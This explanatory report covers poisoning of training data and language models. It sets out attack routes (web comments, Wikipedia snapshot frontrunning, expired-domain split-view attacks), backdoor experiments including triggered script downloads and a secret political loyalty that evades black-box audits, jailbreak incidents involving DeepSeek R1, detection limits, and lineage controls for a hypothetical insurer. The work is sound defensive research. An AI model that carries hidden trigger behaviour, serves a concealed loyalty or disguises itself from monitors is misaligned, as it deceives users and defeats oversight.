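# Data and model poisoning: lineage, change control, adversarial testing and rollback as integrity controls

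## How training data and models get poisoned

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model, or of the data it learns from, so that the model later behaves as an attacker wants. Data poisoning inserts or alters training data. Model poisoning tampers with a model's weights, or with a pre-trained component that others build on. Both attack integrity, the property that nobody has changed data, code or weights secretly or without authority.

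An organisation can protect the integrity of its data and models with records and procedures. Lineage is the full record of a dataset or model version, from its original sources through every change. Change control sets rules on who may alter data, code or weights, who must approve the changes and what the organisation logs. Adversarial testing means attacking one's own pipeline, and rollback means returning a service to an earlier version of a model, its data and its settings. How useful each control is depends on how poison gets in and what it can then do.

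### Training, and how poison differs from bad data

A language model uses a large collection of numbers, called weights, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Pre-training sets most of those numbers. A training program runs the model over billions or trillions of tokens, most of them from the public web, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, more selective dataset to turn the general model into an assistant or fit it to one job. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and sometimes of its training state. A company can skip pre-training by downloading and fine-tuning an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the weights.

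Nobody writes the model's behaviour down as rules. It comes out of the data, so whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the system's logic, as NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) points out. (The US National Security Agency wrote that guidance with partner agencies at home and in Australia, New Zealand and the UK.)

The practical difference between data poisoning and model poisoning is who does the training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records whether the attacker in each attack it covers trained the poisoned model or only provided data for someone else to train on. If the attacker only provided data, the bad examples may still be in the victim's dataset, where an investigator might find them, whereas tampered weights come without that evidence.

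Poor data quality is a separate problem from poisoning. Wrong labels, stale prices and duplicated pages are accidents, and large models tolerate a lot of them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a model can cope with large amounts of random noise and still learn targeted mistakes from a tiny amount of noise designed by an adversary. It may be impossible to tell from a single wrong record whether its author was careless or hostile.

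### What attackers are after

The crudest aim is general degradation, making the model worse at everything. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this sabotage and expect ordinary performance monitoring to catch it fairly easily. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how the damage grows. They trained poisoned models alongside matching clean ones and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law:

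Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are constants fitted to the runs. Halder and colleagues prove that if training responded smoothly to poison, the exponent a would generally equal 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and length of training. Share is the natural unit for this kind of harm, and the shares in these runs were larger than those in studies of stealthier attacks.

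In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to go wrong only on one particular input or topic. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of a dataset of about 400 million (0.00025%) and trained an image classifier on it. In 60% of attempts, the classifier gave a chosen picture the specific wrong label they wanted. When they tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

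A backdoor is hidden behaviour, learned or planted, that appears only in response to an input or condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so it can pass standard evaluations, and a backdoor is hard to find in a finished model.

### Where poison gets in

The public web is the most open route, since anyone can write on parts of it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often one cheap method, posting comments under other people's articles, would get text into training data. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. Of the comments they then simulated, 71.9% survived the page's conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters developers use to discard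 junk. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. However, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, and bot defences that they could not observe would increase the number of pages needed.

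Attackers can poison Wikipedia training data even though volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, because developers train on snapshots, which keep a malicious edit after the live page is corrected. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English edition, its snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and processed articles in a predictable order. In their frontrunning attack, an attacker calculates when the snapshot will reach an article and edits it just beforehand. They could usually predict that time to within about half an hour, and about a third of reversions took more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of articles, though rate limits and bans on the attacker's addresses would probably keep a real campaign well below that.

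An attacker can also poison a curated list of links after it is published. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and serve a new picture from the old address, so later users get a picture the curator never saw. This attack is called split-view poisoning. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, at 2023 prices, 60 dollars a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists with hundreds of millions of entries. To see whether anybody still downloaded such lists, they bought expired domains from ten of them, answered every request with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. The remedy is to publish the list with a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that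 changes if any part of the file changes.

Suppliers and labellers can affect a model more directly, because their work often goes into fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that developers often gather this data through outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that the feasibility of such infiltration is less well studied than attacks through the web. User feedback creates a similar risk, because some developers train on people's ratings of a model's answers. In earlier experiments that Souly and colleagues review, researchers planted backdoors through poisoned ratings. NSA therefore wants verification repeated each time new data or user feedback enters a model.

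Using synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote or rewrote, removes some poison but not all of it. When Graf and colleagues rewrote poisoned text, gibberish strings and crude repeated instructions lost their effect, but about two thirds of the false or slanted claims kept their meaning. A search for the attacker's exact text would miss these claims because rewriting changes their wording.

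A downloaded base model contains whatever its maker put in it, plus any changes made by someone who tampered with the files before they were downloaded. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, treats the spread of compromised model files to downstream users as a distinct attack. The NSA advises caution with any base model whose developer gives no assurances about its training data.

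An employee with the right access doesn't need any of these methods, because they can edit the dataset, the training code or a saved checkpoint directly. This is why the NSA tells organisations to guard data against their own staff from the moment it arrives.

### The 250-document result

Before October 2025, research on poisoned pre-training assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the data, often 0.1%. This made large models seem hard to poison, because 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text to insert. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a percentage is the right measure of what an attacker needs.

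They pre-trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and ran the two smaller sizes again with half and with double that amount. Training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

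Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. This taught the model that gibberish follows the trigger. To test for this, the team gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the outputs. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

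The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The effect hardly differed between the two models, even though the share differed by a factor of about 22. The backdoor also took hold at a similar stage of training across sizes, most clearly in the runs with 500 documents.

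It is less clear why the number of poisoned samples should matter more than their share of the training data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of sequential weight updates that include poison, however much clean text comes between them. In support, they found that the attack needed more poisoned samples when many were packed into the same batch, which leaves fewer such updates.

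The pattern held in two further settings. The team resumed training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack required, and the model still behaved normally without the trigger.

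The well-known figure of 250 documents is easy to overinterpret. The team tried only three quantities, so the threshold for this attack lies somewhere between 100 and 250. Producing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. The pre-training experiments did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product, and in the Pythia runs further clean training slowly weakened it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that 13 billion parameters is far below frontier size, and that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for leaking data.

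### What the 2026 studies add

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used poisoned data to teach models a more dangerous behaviour, responding to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. With 0.1% of the pre-training corpus poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the 4-billion model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The smallest model did so on 13.1%. Three stages of clean training after pre-training failed to remove the backdoor, and the poisoned models matched clean ones on capability tests.

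The attack is less alarming given the number of documents it used. By the paper's ratio, 0.1% of that corpus is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500, ten times the widely cited 250, with a rare string of characters as the trigger. The model then issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, against 20.0% in the matching run at the full dose. This was a single run with a weaker trigger, so it settles little, but nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can plant a behaviour like this one through pre-training.

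Larger models may be either more or less vulnerable to poisoning. Graf and colleagues poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one brand over a rival. At a 0.1% dose, the largest model's preference shifted by 19 percentage points after pre-training, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept 7.4 points of an 18.6-point shift. Larger models therefore lost more of the poisoned preference in this study, whereas they were more vulnerable in the experiments of Hu and colleagues. The two studies differ in the behaviours, the fine-tuning and most of the model sizes they tested, and neither tested a model close to frontier size.

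### Incidents outside the laboratory

People try to poison training data, and some of their output reaches public datasets. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced tools that opponents of AI run against web crawlers. One, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate mistakes, and Common Crawl stored 14 of its documents in the first half of 2026. Another, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text, and a page from it turned up in FineWeb, a public pre-training dataset. This evidence is strong because the researchers checked the archived pages themselves.

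Zhang and colleagues also ran Poison Fountain's code through a published set of data filters. It passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code, although 66.5% of the samples they inspected by hand contained defects. The filters check the code's form but not its correctness. The researchers did not train a model on any of this material, so their work documents attempted poisoning but does not show whether it harms a model.

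The best-known claim of a successful attack concerns R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the post *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that a prompt mentioning Pliny, a pseudonymous specialist in getting models past their safety rules, made R1 drop its restrictions even though the model had no internet access. They conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's public code repository of such prompts. Banerjee and Aarne present this as an established attack, citing only that post.

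The evidence is weak because it consists of one prompt, and one of the two authors is the person credited with the poisoning. They show no training data and no confirmation from DeepSeek. R1 may well have been trained on text about Pliny, but the prompt also openly asks the model to "liberate" itself, and such requests sometimes work on unpoisoned models. A convincing test would compare R1 with a version trained without the repository. In a similar episode with the Chinese model Qwen, covered in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks attributed the effect to web search, saying the model had fetched Pliny's text while answering. That is prompt injection, which doesn't change the model's weights.

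Researchers have also reported behaviour in R1 that resembles a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that the model's code was up to 50% more likely to contain severe vulnerabilities when prompts touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. The behaviour appears real, but no one has traced it to poisoning. According to TechNadu's *DeepSeek AI Vulnerabilities Tied to Political Triggers*, the study describes an unintended side effect of training as a more likely explanation than deliberate design.

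Other cases are demonstrations that their creators disclosed. The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, an open model that its author trained to insert backdoors into some of the code it writes. It shows that one developer can poison a model, and it had no victims. Carlini and colleagues looked for split-view poisoning in two of the vulnerable image datasets by searching for domains that had changed hands and begun serving different pictures. They found no sign of an attack.

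### An insurer as a worked case

A hypothetical insurer fine-tunes an open-weight model every week on records from outside suppliers, starting each release from the previous release's weights. One supplier's delivery contains records that an attacker planted to teach the model a backdoor.

| Feature of the case | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Open-weight, 8 billion parameters |
| Training data | 2,000,000 records from 40 suppliers |
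| Poison | 250 records from one supplier |
| Poison enters | Week 10 |
| Discovery | Just after the week 16 release |
| Last release before the poison | Week 9 |
| Releases trained after the poison entered | 7 (weeks 10 to 16) |

The 250 records are one in every 8,000, or 0.0125% of the data. An employee who read 1,000 records chosen at random would have about a 12% chance of seeing at least one poisoned record, and would still have to recognise it. The dwell time, which is the time between the poison's entry and its discovery, was a little over six weeks. The week 10 release started from clean weights and took in the poison during training. Each of the six releases from week 11 to week 16 started from weights that the poison had already affected.

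The case assumes that 250 records were enough to implant the backdoor, which is uncertain. Souly and colleagues ran fine-tuning experiments on a model of the same size, but their largest clean dataset held 100,000 examples, a twentieth of the insurer's.

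## What backdoor detection can and cannot settle

The insurer trained seven affected releases before anyone discovered the 250 poisoned records. Testing each finished model for a backdoor would have been an obvious precaution. Researchers have built many detectors, and some work well on some backdoors. Which detectors a tester can use depends on what the tester has access to.

| Approach | Weights | Training data | Clean reference model | Also needed |
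| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for the trigger | For gradient search, but not for trying candidates one by one | No | No | The behaviour to look for |
| Reading internal activity | Yes | Only for some older methods | No | Inputs the tester trusts |
| Comparing a model with its parent | Usually, for both models | No | Yes, the parent | Someone to interpret the differences |
| Prompting the model | No | No | No | A guess about what it is hiding |
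| Screening the training data | No | Yes | No | A person or model to judge the records |

The last row is a test of the data rather than the model, but it is the natural alternative to the others. The insurer is better placed than most testers because it has the weights, the training records and the original base model, though it can't be sure that any of them is clean.

### Searching for the trigger

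A tester who finds the input that triggers a backdoor has good evidence that the backdoor exists. Testers can look for this input by inserting candidate words into ordinary prompts and checking whether the model misbehaves. They can also use gradient search, which uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to a string of tokens would most increase the chance of the unwanted behaviour, makes a change and repeats.

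In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried both on about 800 backdoored models, which they fine-tuned from six open models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, turned its answers negative, made it label harmful prompts as safe, or made it disparage one named person. Poison made up 10% of the training mixture in most models. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but not the training data or a clean copy of the model.

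Three versions of gradient search never recovered a planted trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get a model past its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor. A simpler method worked much better, in which the team put each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour followed. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

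That result makes the method look more effective than it would be in practice, because the team deliberately added the trigger to the candidate pool and inserted every candidate at the position the trigger had occupied in training. A real defender would know neither the trigger nor its position. Longer triggers are also much harder to find by trial, since a pool of 24,000 tokens yields 576 million ordered pairs. The attack on a named person had no trigger word and was instead triggered by the person as a subject of conversation.

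A high score doesn't prove that a token is a trigger, either. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the median ordinary token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a smaller model used as a safety classifier, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking didn't help identify it. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false candidates with a second measurement that uses the weights to check how a candidate suppresses the model's normal behaviour. They also argue that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, which seems right, although careless fine-tuning could produce the same weakness.

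Gradient search works better when the defender knows exactly what the backdoor makes the model write. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gave an older search method the planted reply and used it to help reconstruct triggers made of one to ten strings, all of which had to be present. With up to eight strings, its suggestions provided enough examples to learn the trigger rule with 95% accuracy. With ten, most runs did not reach that accuracy. An organisation investigating a reported incident might know the planted reply, but one doing a routine check before release would not.

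### Reading internal activity

A model computes intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and output. A common type of detector records the activations on ordinary inputs and flags any new input whose activations look unusual. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that some early methods analyse the poisoned training set, so someone who has only the model cannot use them. Other methods train a simple probe to recognise a particular kind of misbehaviour, which requires a hypothesis about what the misbehaviour is.

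Researchers usually score these detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC covers all possible alarm thresholds, operators can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect at the threshold they choose.

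Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, developed an alternative that does not depend on activations. They nudge the model's weights at random many times and track its loss, a measure of error, on a small set of trusted inputs and on the input under test. If the model handles the new input by its usual mechanisms, the losses should rise and fall together. If a backdoor produced the answer, they should not. The score for an input x is

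score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(loss on z, loss on x)

where the correlation runs over the nudged versions of the model, and a low score is suspicious. The loss on x measures how well each nudged version reproduces the original model's own answer, so nobody needs to know the right one.

| Backdoor | Four activation-based detectors (AUROC) | Functional attribution (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
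| Fixed phrase, 8 billion parameters, end of training | 0.830 to 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Set off by a user's occupation, 2 billion parameters | 0.454 to 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to disguise its activations, 2 billion parameters | 0.365 to 0.910 | 1.000 |

The new method scored between 0.987 and 0.992 on the fixed-phrase backdoor at three stages of training, but by the last stage the best older detectors were almost as good. It had a clearer advantage on the other two backdoors. The second backdoor made the model hostile if a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, and three of the four older detectors performed near chance on it.

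These impressive scores are for recognising triggered inputs, not poisoned models. A tester who has never seen the trigger can't supply a triggered input, so the method could not clear the insurer's week 10 model for release. It could monitor the model in service and might detect an attacker using the trigger. It takes far more computing than reading activations, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less computing.

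Detection may also depend on how much of the training data was poisoned. Keenan and colleagues tested this on image models, using a rating that rises with blocked attacks and falls with lost accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Their best method for checking inputs one at a time scored 0.93 when 5% of the data was poisoned and 0.63 when 0.1% was. The insurer's share is smaller still, at 0.0125%, but results from image classifiers may not carry over to language models.

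Attackers can also train a backdoored model to look normal, though this can weaken the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to stay close to a clean copy on ordinary inputs. Many of the backdoors that turned answers negative survived this, but those that removed refusals worked on only about 9% of harmful requests, down from 39%.

### Comparing a model with its parent

A fine-tuned model usually has a public parent, so a tester can look at what the fine-tuning changed. In the weight-based version of this method, known as model diffing, the tester subtracts one set of weights from the other:

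ΔW = W(suspect) − W(parent)

A standard decomposition then finds the few directions in which each layer changed most, and a further step lists the words each direction makes the model more likely to produce. If a backdoor makes the model mention whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list.

Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoors into a 4-billion-parameter model, training one of them in two ways, which produced six models. They also made a second version of each that hid the backdoor's vocabulary on ordinary prompts. For 11 of the 12 models, the best method placed a word naming the backdoor in its top ten, without needing the trigger or the training data.

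The insurer should not expect results like these. Poisoned rows made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in every case, and Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that in a large, legitimate fine-tune the biggest changes would mostly reflect the legitimate material. They also knew which words to look for when scoring the lists. Each of the two evasion techniques they tried defeated some of the detection methods, and no method withstood both.

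Their most useful precaution was to train a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one of the backdoors that removed refusals, words about refusal ranked as high on the control's list as on the backdoored model's. The comparison had picked up a real effect of fine-tuning that was unrelated to the trigger, and without the control this would have looked like a successful detection.

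The parent of the insurer's week 16 model is the week 15 model, which already has the backdoor, so subtracting one from the other could cancel out much of what the tester is looking for. A useful comparison would need the week 9 release or the original base model, and the insurer can make it only if it kept one of them.

### Prompting the model, or reading its data

The easiest test is to talk to the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried this on models with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. They fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. All three models did so in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger this behavior, and almost never when the politician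 or the circumstances were different.

The auditors could send prompts and read replies, but could not see the weights. Among other techniques, they asked the models directly about hidden loyalties, wrote the opening words of an answer for them to continue, and had them play both sides of a conversation. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew. Auditors who knew only that a secret loyalty might exist detected nothing, and neither did those who also knew the circumstances that activated it. Once they knew which politician benefited, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time. Each rate comes from only 30 replies, but at the two lower levels of knowledge the rate was zero for all five techniques and every model.

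The team then reduced the poisoned conversations to 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the training data by adding more ordinary ones, keeping the model's exposure to the poisoned conversations roughly constant. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations designed to elicit it. No prompting technique exposed it more than 3.3% of the time, even with the politician's name.

Reading the training data worked better. Another language model rated 100 random conversations from each dataset from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. At the three dilutions, 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3 top-rated conversations were poisoned. These counts are small. A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the top rating probably missed more than half of them.

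The poisoned data was also conspicuous because it showed an assistant urging people towards political violence, and Lamerton and Roger note that subtler data might escape such a monitor. The experiment still gives an organisation a good reason to keep its training data, since reading it gave people evidence that they could not get by questioning the model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

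Every detector so far has failed on something, which leaves open whether a better one would succeed. Cryptography gives a partial answer for one kind of attacker. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier, such as a bank that wants one for loan applications. A dishonest trainer returns a backdoored classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can make a tiny change to any application that reverses the decision.

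Their definition of "undetectable" is strict. Let h be a classifier from honest training and h′ the backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1]| is negligible

No test that runs in a feasible amount of time is noticeably more likely to flag the backdoored classifier than the honest one. This holds even for tests that nobody has invented yet.

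Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. The first applies to any classifier and uses a digital signature, a cryptographic mark on a piece of data that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest and, if so, overrides the classifier's output. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot tell the backdoored classifier from the original. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

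Someone who could read the weights might notice the signature-checking component, but couldn't find an input that activates it. The other result removes even this chance of detection for certain simple networks, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The trainer uses the customer's data and the agreed algorithm, but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. The tester can inspect all the weights and training data and still find nothing, assuming that certain problems about geometric lattices are hard even for quantum computers.

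If its cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem means that no efficient detector can certify every model from an untrusted trainer. But it applies only to classifiers, and the result for testers with full access covers only shallow networks of a few special types. It doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model, or that ordinary backdoors are undetectable.

The insurer's supplier is a weaker attacker than the dishonest trainer, who can choose the weights, the architecture and the random numbers. The supplier can only add examples and hope that somebody else's training program learns the intended behaviour from them. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably not meet their standard of undetectability.

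Kaneko has since proved a related limit. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and can convey it only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training produces a model that follows the rule, training is a way to learn the rule from examples. A defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples could recover the rule by running the same procedure. A rule too hard for anyone to learn therefore could not be planted this way.

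In experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, keeping the backdoor rule secret did not help the attacker. With 10,000 trigger examples, attackers planted a learnable rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was too hard to learn, both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, and it gives the insurer no way to learn that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples of the trigger. In week 12 the insurer has 250 of them but doesn't know which records they are. After the discovery in week 16 it knows, and could use them to work out what else might set off the backdoor.

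### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If some backdoors cannot be detected, a defender might try to clean every model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

One defense against backdoors avoids giving the model the real input. Suppose a program that adds numbers gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so repeating the process with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum. An attacker can corrupt the program's answer to one chosen input, but defeating this method would require corrupting its answers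 to random inputs, which would make the program visibly inaccurate.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that versions of this method work when the true answers lie close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to a simple yes-or-no function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. The assumption is about the task, so the defender doesn't need to trust the model. The proofs don't cover language models, and it is hard to see how anyone would split a request to summarise an insurance claim into random requests whose answers add up to the summary.

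Practical methods for language models lack such proofs. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) teach a suspect model extra material and then make it unlearn that material. They find that this also removes older backdoors. They report that attacks then succeed about 1% of the time, while accuracy on clean inputs is about 99%. The step that decides whether a model needs treatment compares it with a clean reference model, although they present the method as not needing one.

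A cruder approach is to delete parts of the network. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate the words of a text to one another. The success rate of backdoors meant to override refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general-knowledge test.

All these success rates come from researchers who planted the trigger and could test whether it still worked. The insurer could apply the same treatment to its week 16 model, but without knowing the trigger it could not directly confirm that the backdoor was gone.

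### How far to trust an alarm

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Nobody knows the true share, so these numbers are only for illustration. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
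| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, or about 1.8%. In symbols,

P(poisoned | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 clean models. A pass cuts the chance that a model is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500, but most of the reassurance comes from the low starting chance.

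Screening records has the same problem. If a monitor with these error rates were run on all 2,000,000 of the insurer's records, it would flag about 225 of the 250 poisoned records and nearly 100,000 clean ones.

An alarm is more likely to be correct when there is already a reason to suspect a backdoor. Suppose the insurer hears that one of its suppliers has been compromised, and its records show that the week 10 release was trained on that supplier's delivery. If the insurer now puts the chance of a backdoor at 50%, an alarm from the same detector raises it to about 95%. The detector is no more accurate than before, but the insurer could use its records to identify which release to test.

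### Detection and governance as separate jobs

An organisation uses detection to find out whether a particular model misbehaves, and governance (lineage, change control and rollback) to find out what went into the model, who approved it, what else it reached and whether the model can be rolled back.

If a detector had correctly flagged the insurer's week 16 model, the insurer would know to stop using it. It would not know whether the backdoor came from the base model, one of the 40 suppliers or an employee. It also would not know whether another team had trained on the same delivery, or whether the week 15 release was safe to return to. Running the detector on older releases would help a little, but they share the same backdoor, so a detector that missed it in one might well miss it in the others. Dated records of what each release was trained on would narrow the search, though identifying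 the poisoned training records would take further work. To roll back, the insurer would need a copy of the model saved before week 10.

The case for governance has a gap, because lineage records and hashes cannot distinguish poisoned data from clean data once both have been approved. The supplier sent its 250 poisoned records through the normal channel, and an authorised employee accepted them. Every lineage entry would be accurate, and every hash would match, because nobody altered the files after the insurer accepted them. Even a perfect record-keeping system would have tracked the poisoned records through seven releases without showing anything wrong. Something else has to raise the alarm, whether a detector, a data monitor, a customer's complaint or a warning from the supplier.

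Detectors are also getting better. Keenan and colleagues' detector scored 0.982 on a backdoor that left three older methods near chance, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found most of their backdoors without knowing the trigger. If the insurer had run a reliable detector on every release, it would have caught the backdoor in week 10. It would have had to withdraw one bad model instead of seven, and would have had much less use for a detailed history. How much an organisation should spend on lineage therefore depends partly on how good detection becomes.

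Backdoor detection is not currently reliable enough to replace the records. Its best results come from tests on backdoors that researchers planted themselves, usually with far more poisoned data than the insurer received, and several methods failed against attackers who had prepared for them. Even with a perfect detector, the insurer would still need a clean model to restore.

Governance and detection are both weakest at the base model. The insurer downloaded it, so the insurer's lineage records begin with a file made by an outside developer, who is in the position of the dishonest trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues discussed a remedy in 2022, in which the trainer proves cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm correctly, using random numbers it could not rig. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The customer must also be able to specify the algorithm,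 which a company that downloads a finished model may be unable to do because it relies on the developer's expertise as well as its computers. For now, the insurer has to decide whether it trusts the developer.

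## Recording the lineage of a dataset

To trace a suspicious record to its source, the insurer needs notes made when the record arrived. Those notes may be impossible to reconstruct six weeks later, after scripts have filtered, merged and reformatted the data. They also have to be hard to falsify, because an employee who can edit the training data may be able to edit the notes too.

### From the supplier to the training run

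The guidance that NSA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners issued in May 2025 covers most of the procedure, and Banerjee and Aarne add some detail on what to capture. For the insurer, the steps would be:

1. Identify the source. The insurer notes which of its 40 suppliers sent the delivery, and where that supplier got the records.
2. Capture each item with its address and time. For a web page, this means a stable address and the moment of download. For a delivery, it means the file name, the account that sent it and the time it arrived.
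3. Hash the raw item before any of the insurer's own programs change it. If the supplier has provided a hash, the insurer compares the two.
4. Sign the dataset as it stood on arrival.
5. Log every filter or edit as a new version. The original stays in the database, and the changed data goes in as a new entry with a description of the change and the signature of the person who made it.
6. Check the signature again when training starts.

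The signature in step 4 is needed because an attacker who can change both a file and its stored hash can compute a new hash that matches. If the insurer has signed the original hash, the attacker would also need its private key. This protection disappears if the key is stored on the same server as the data.

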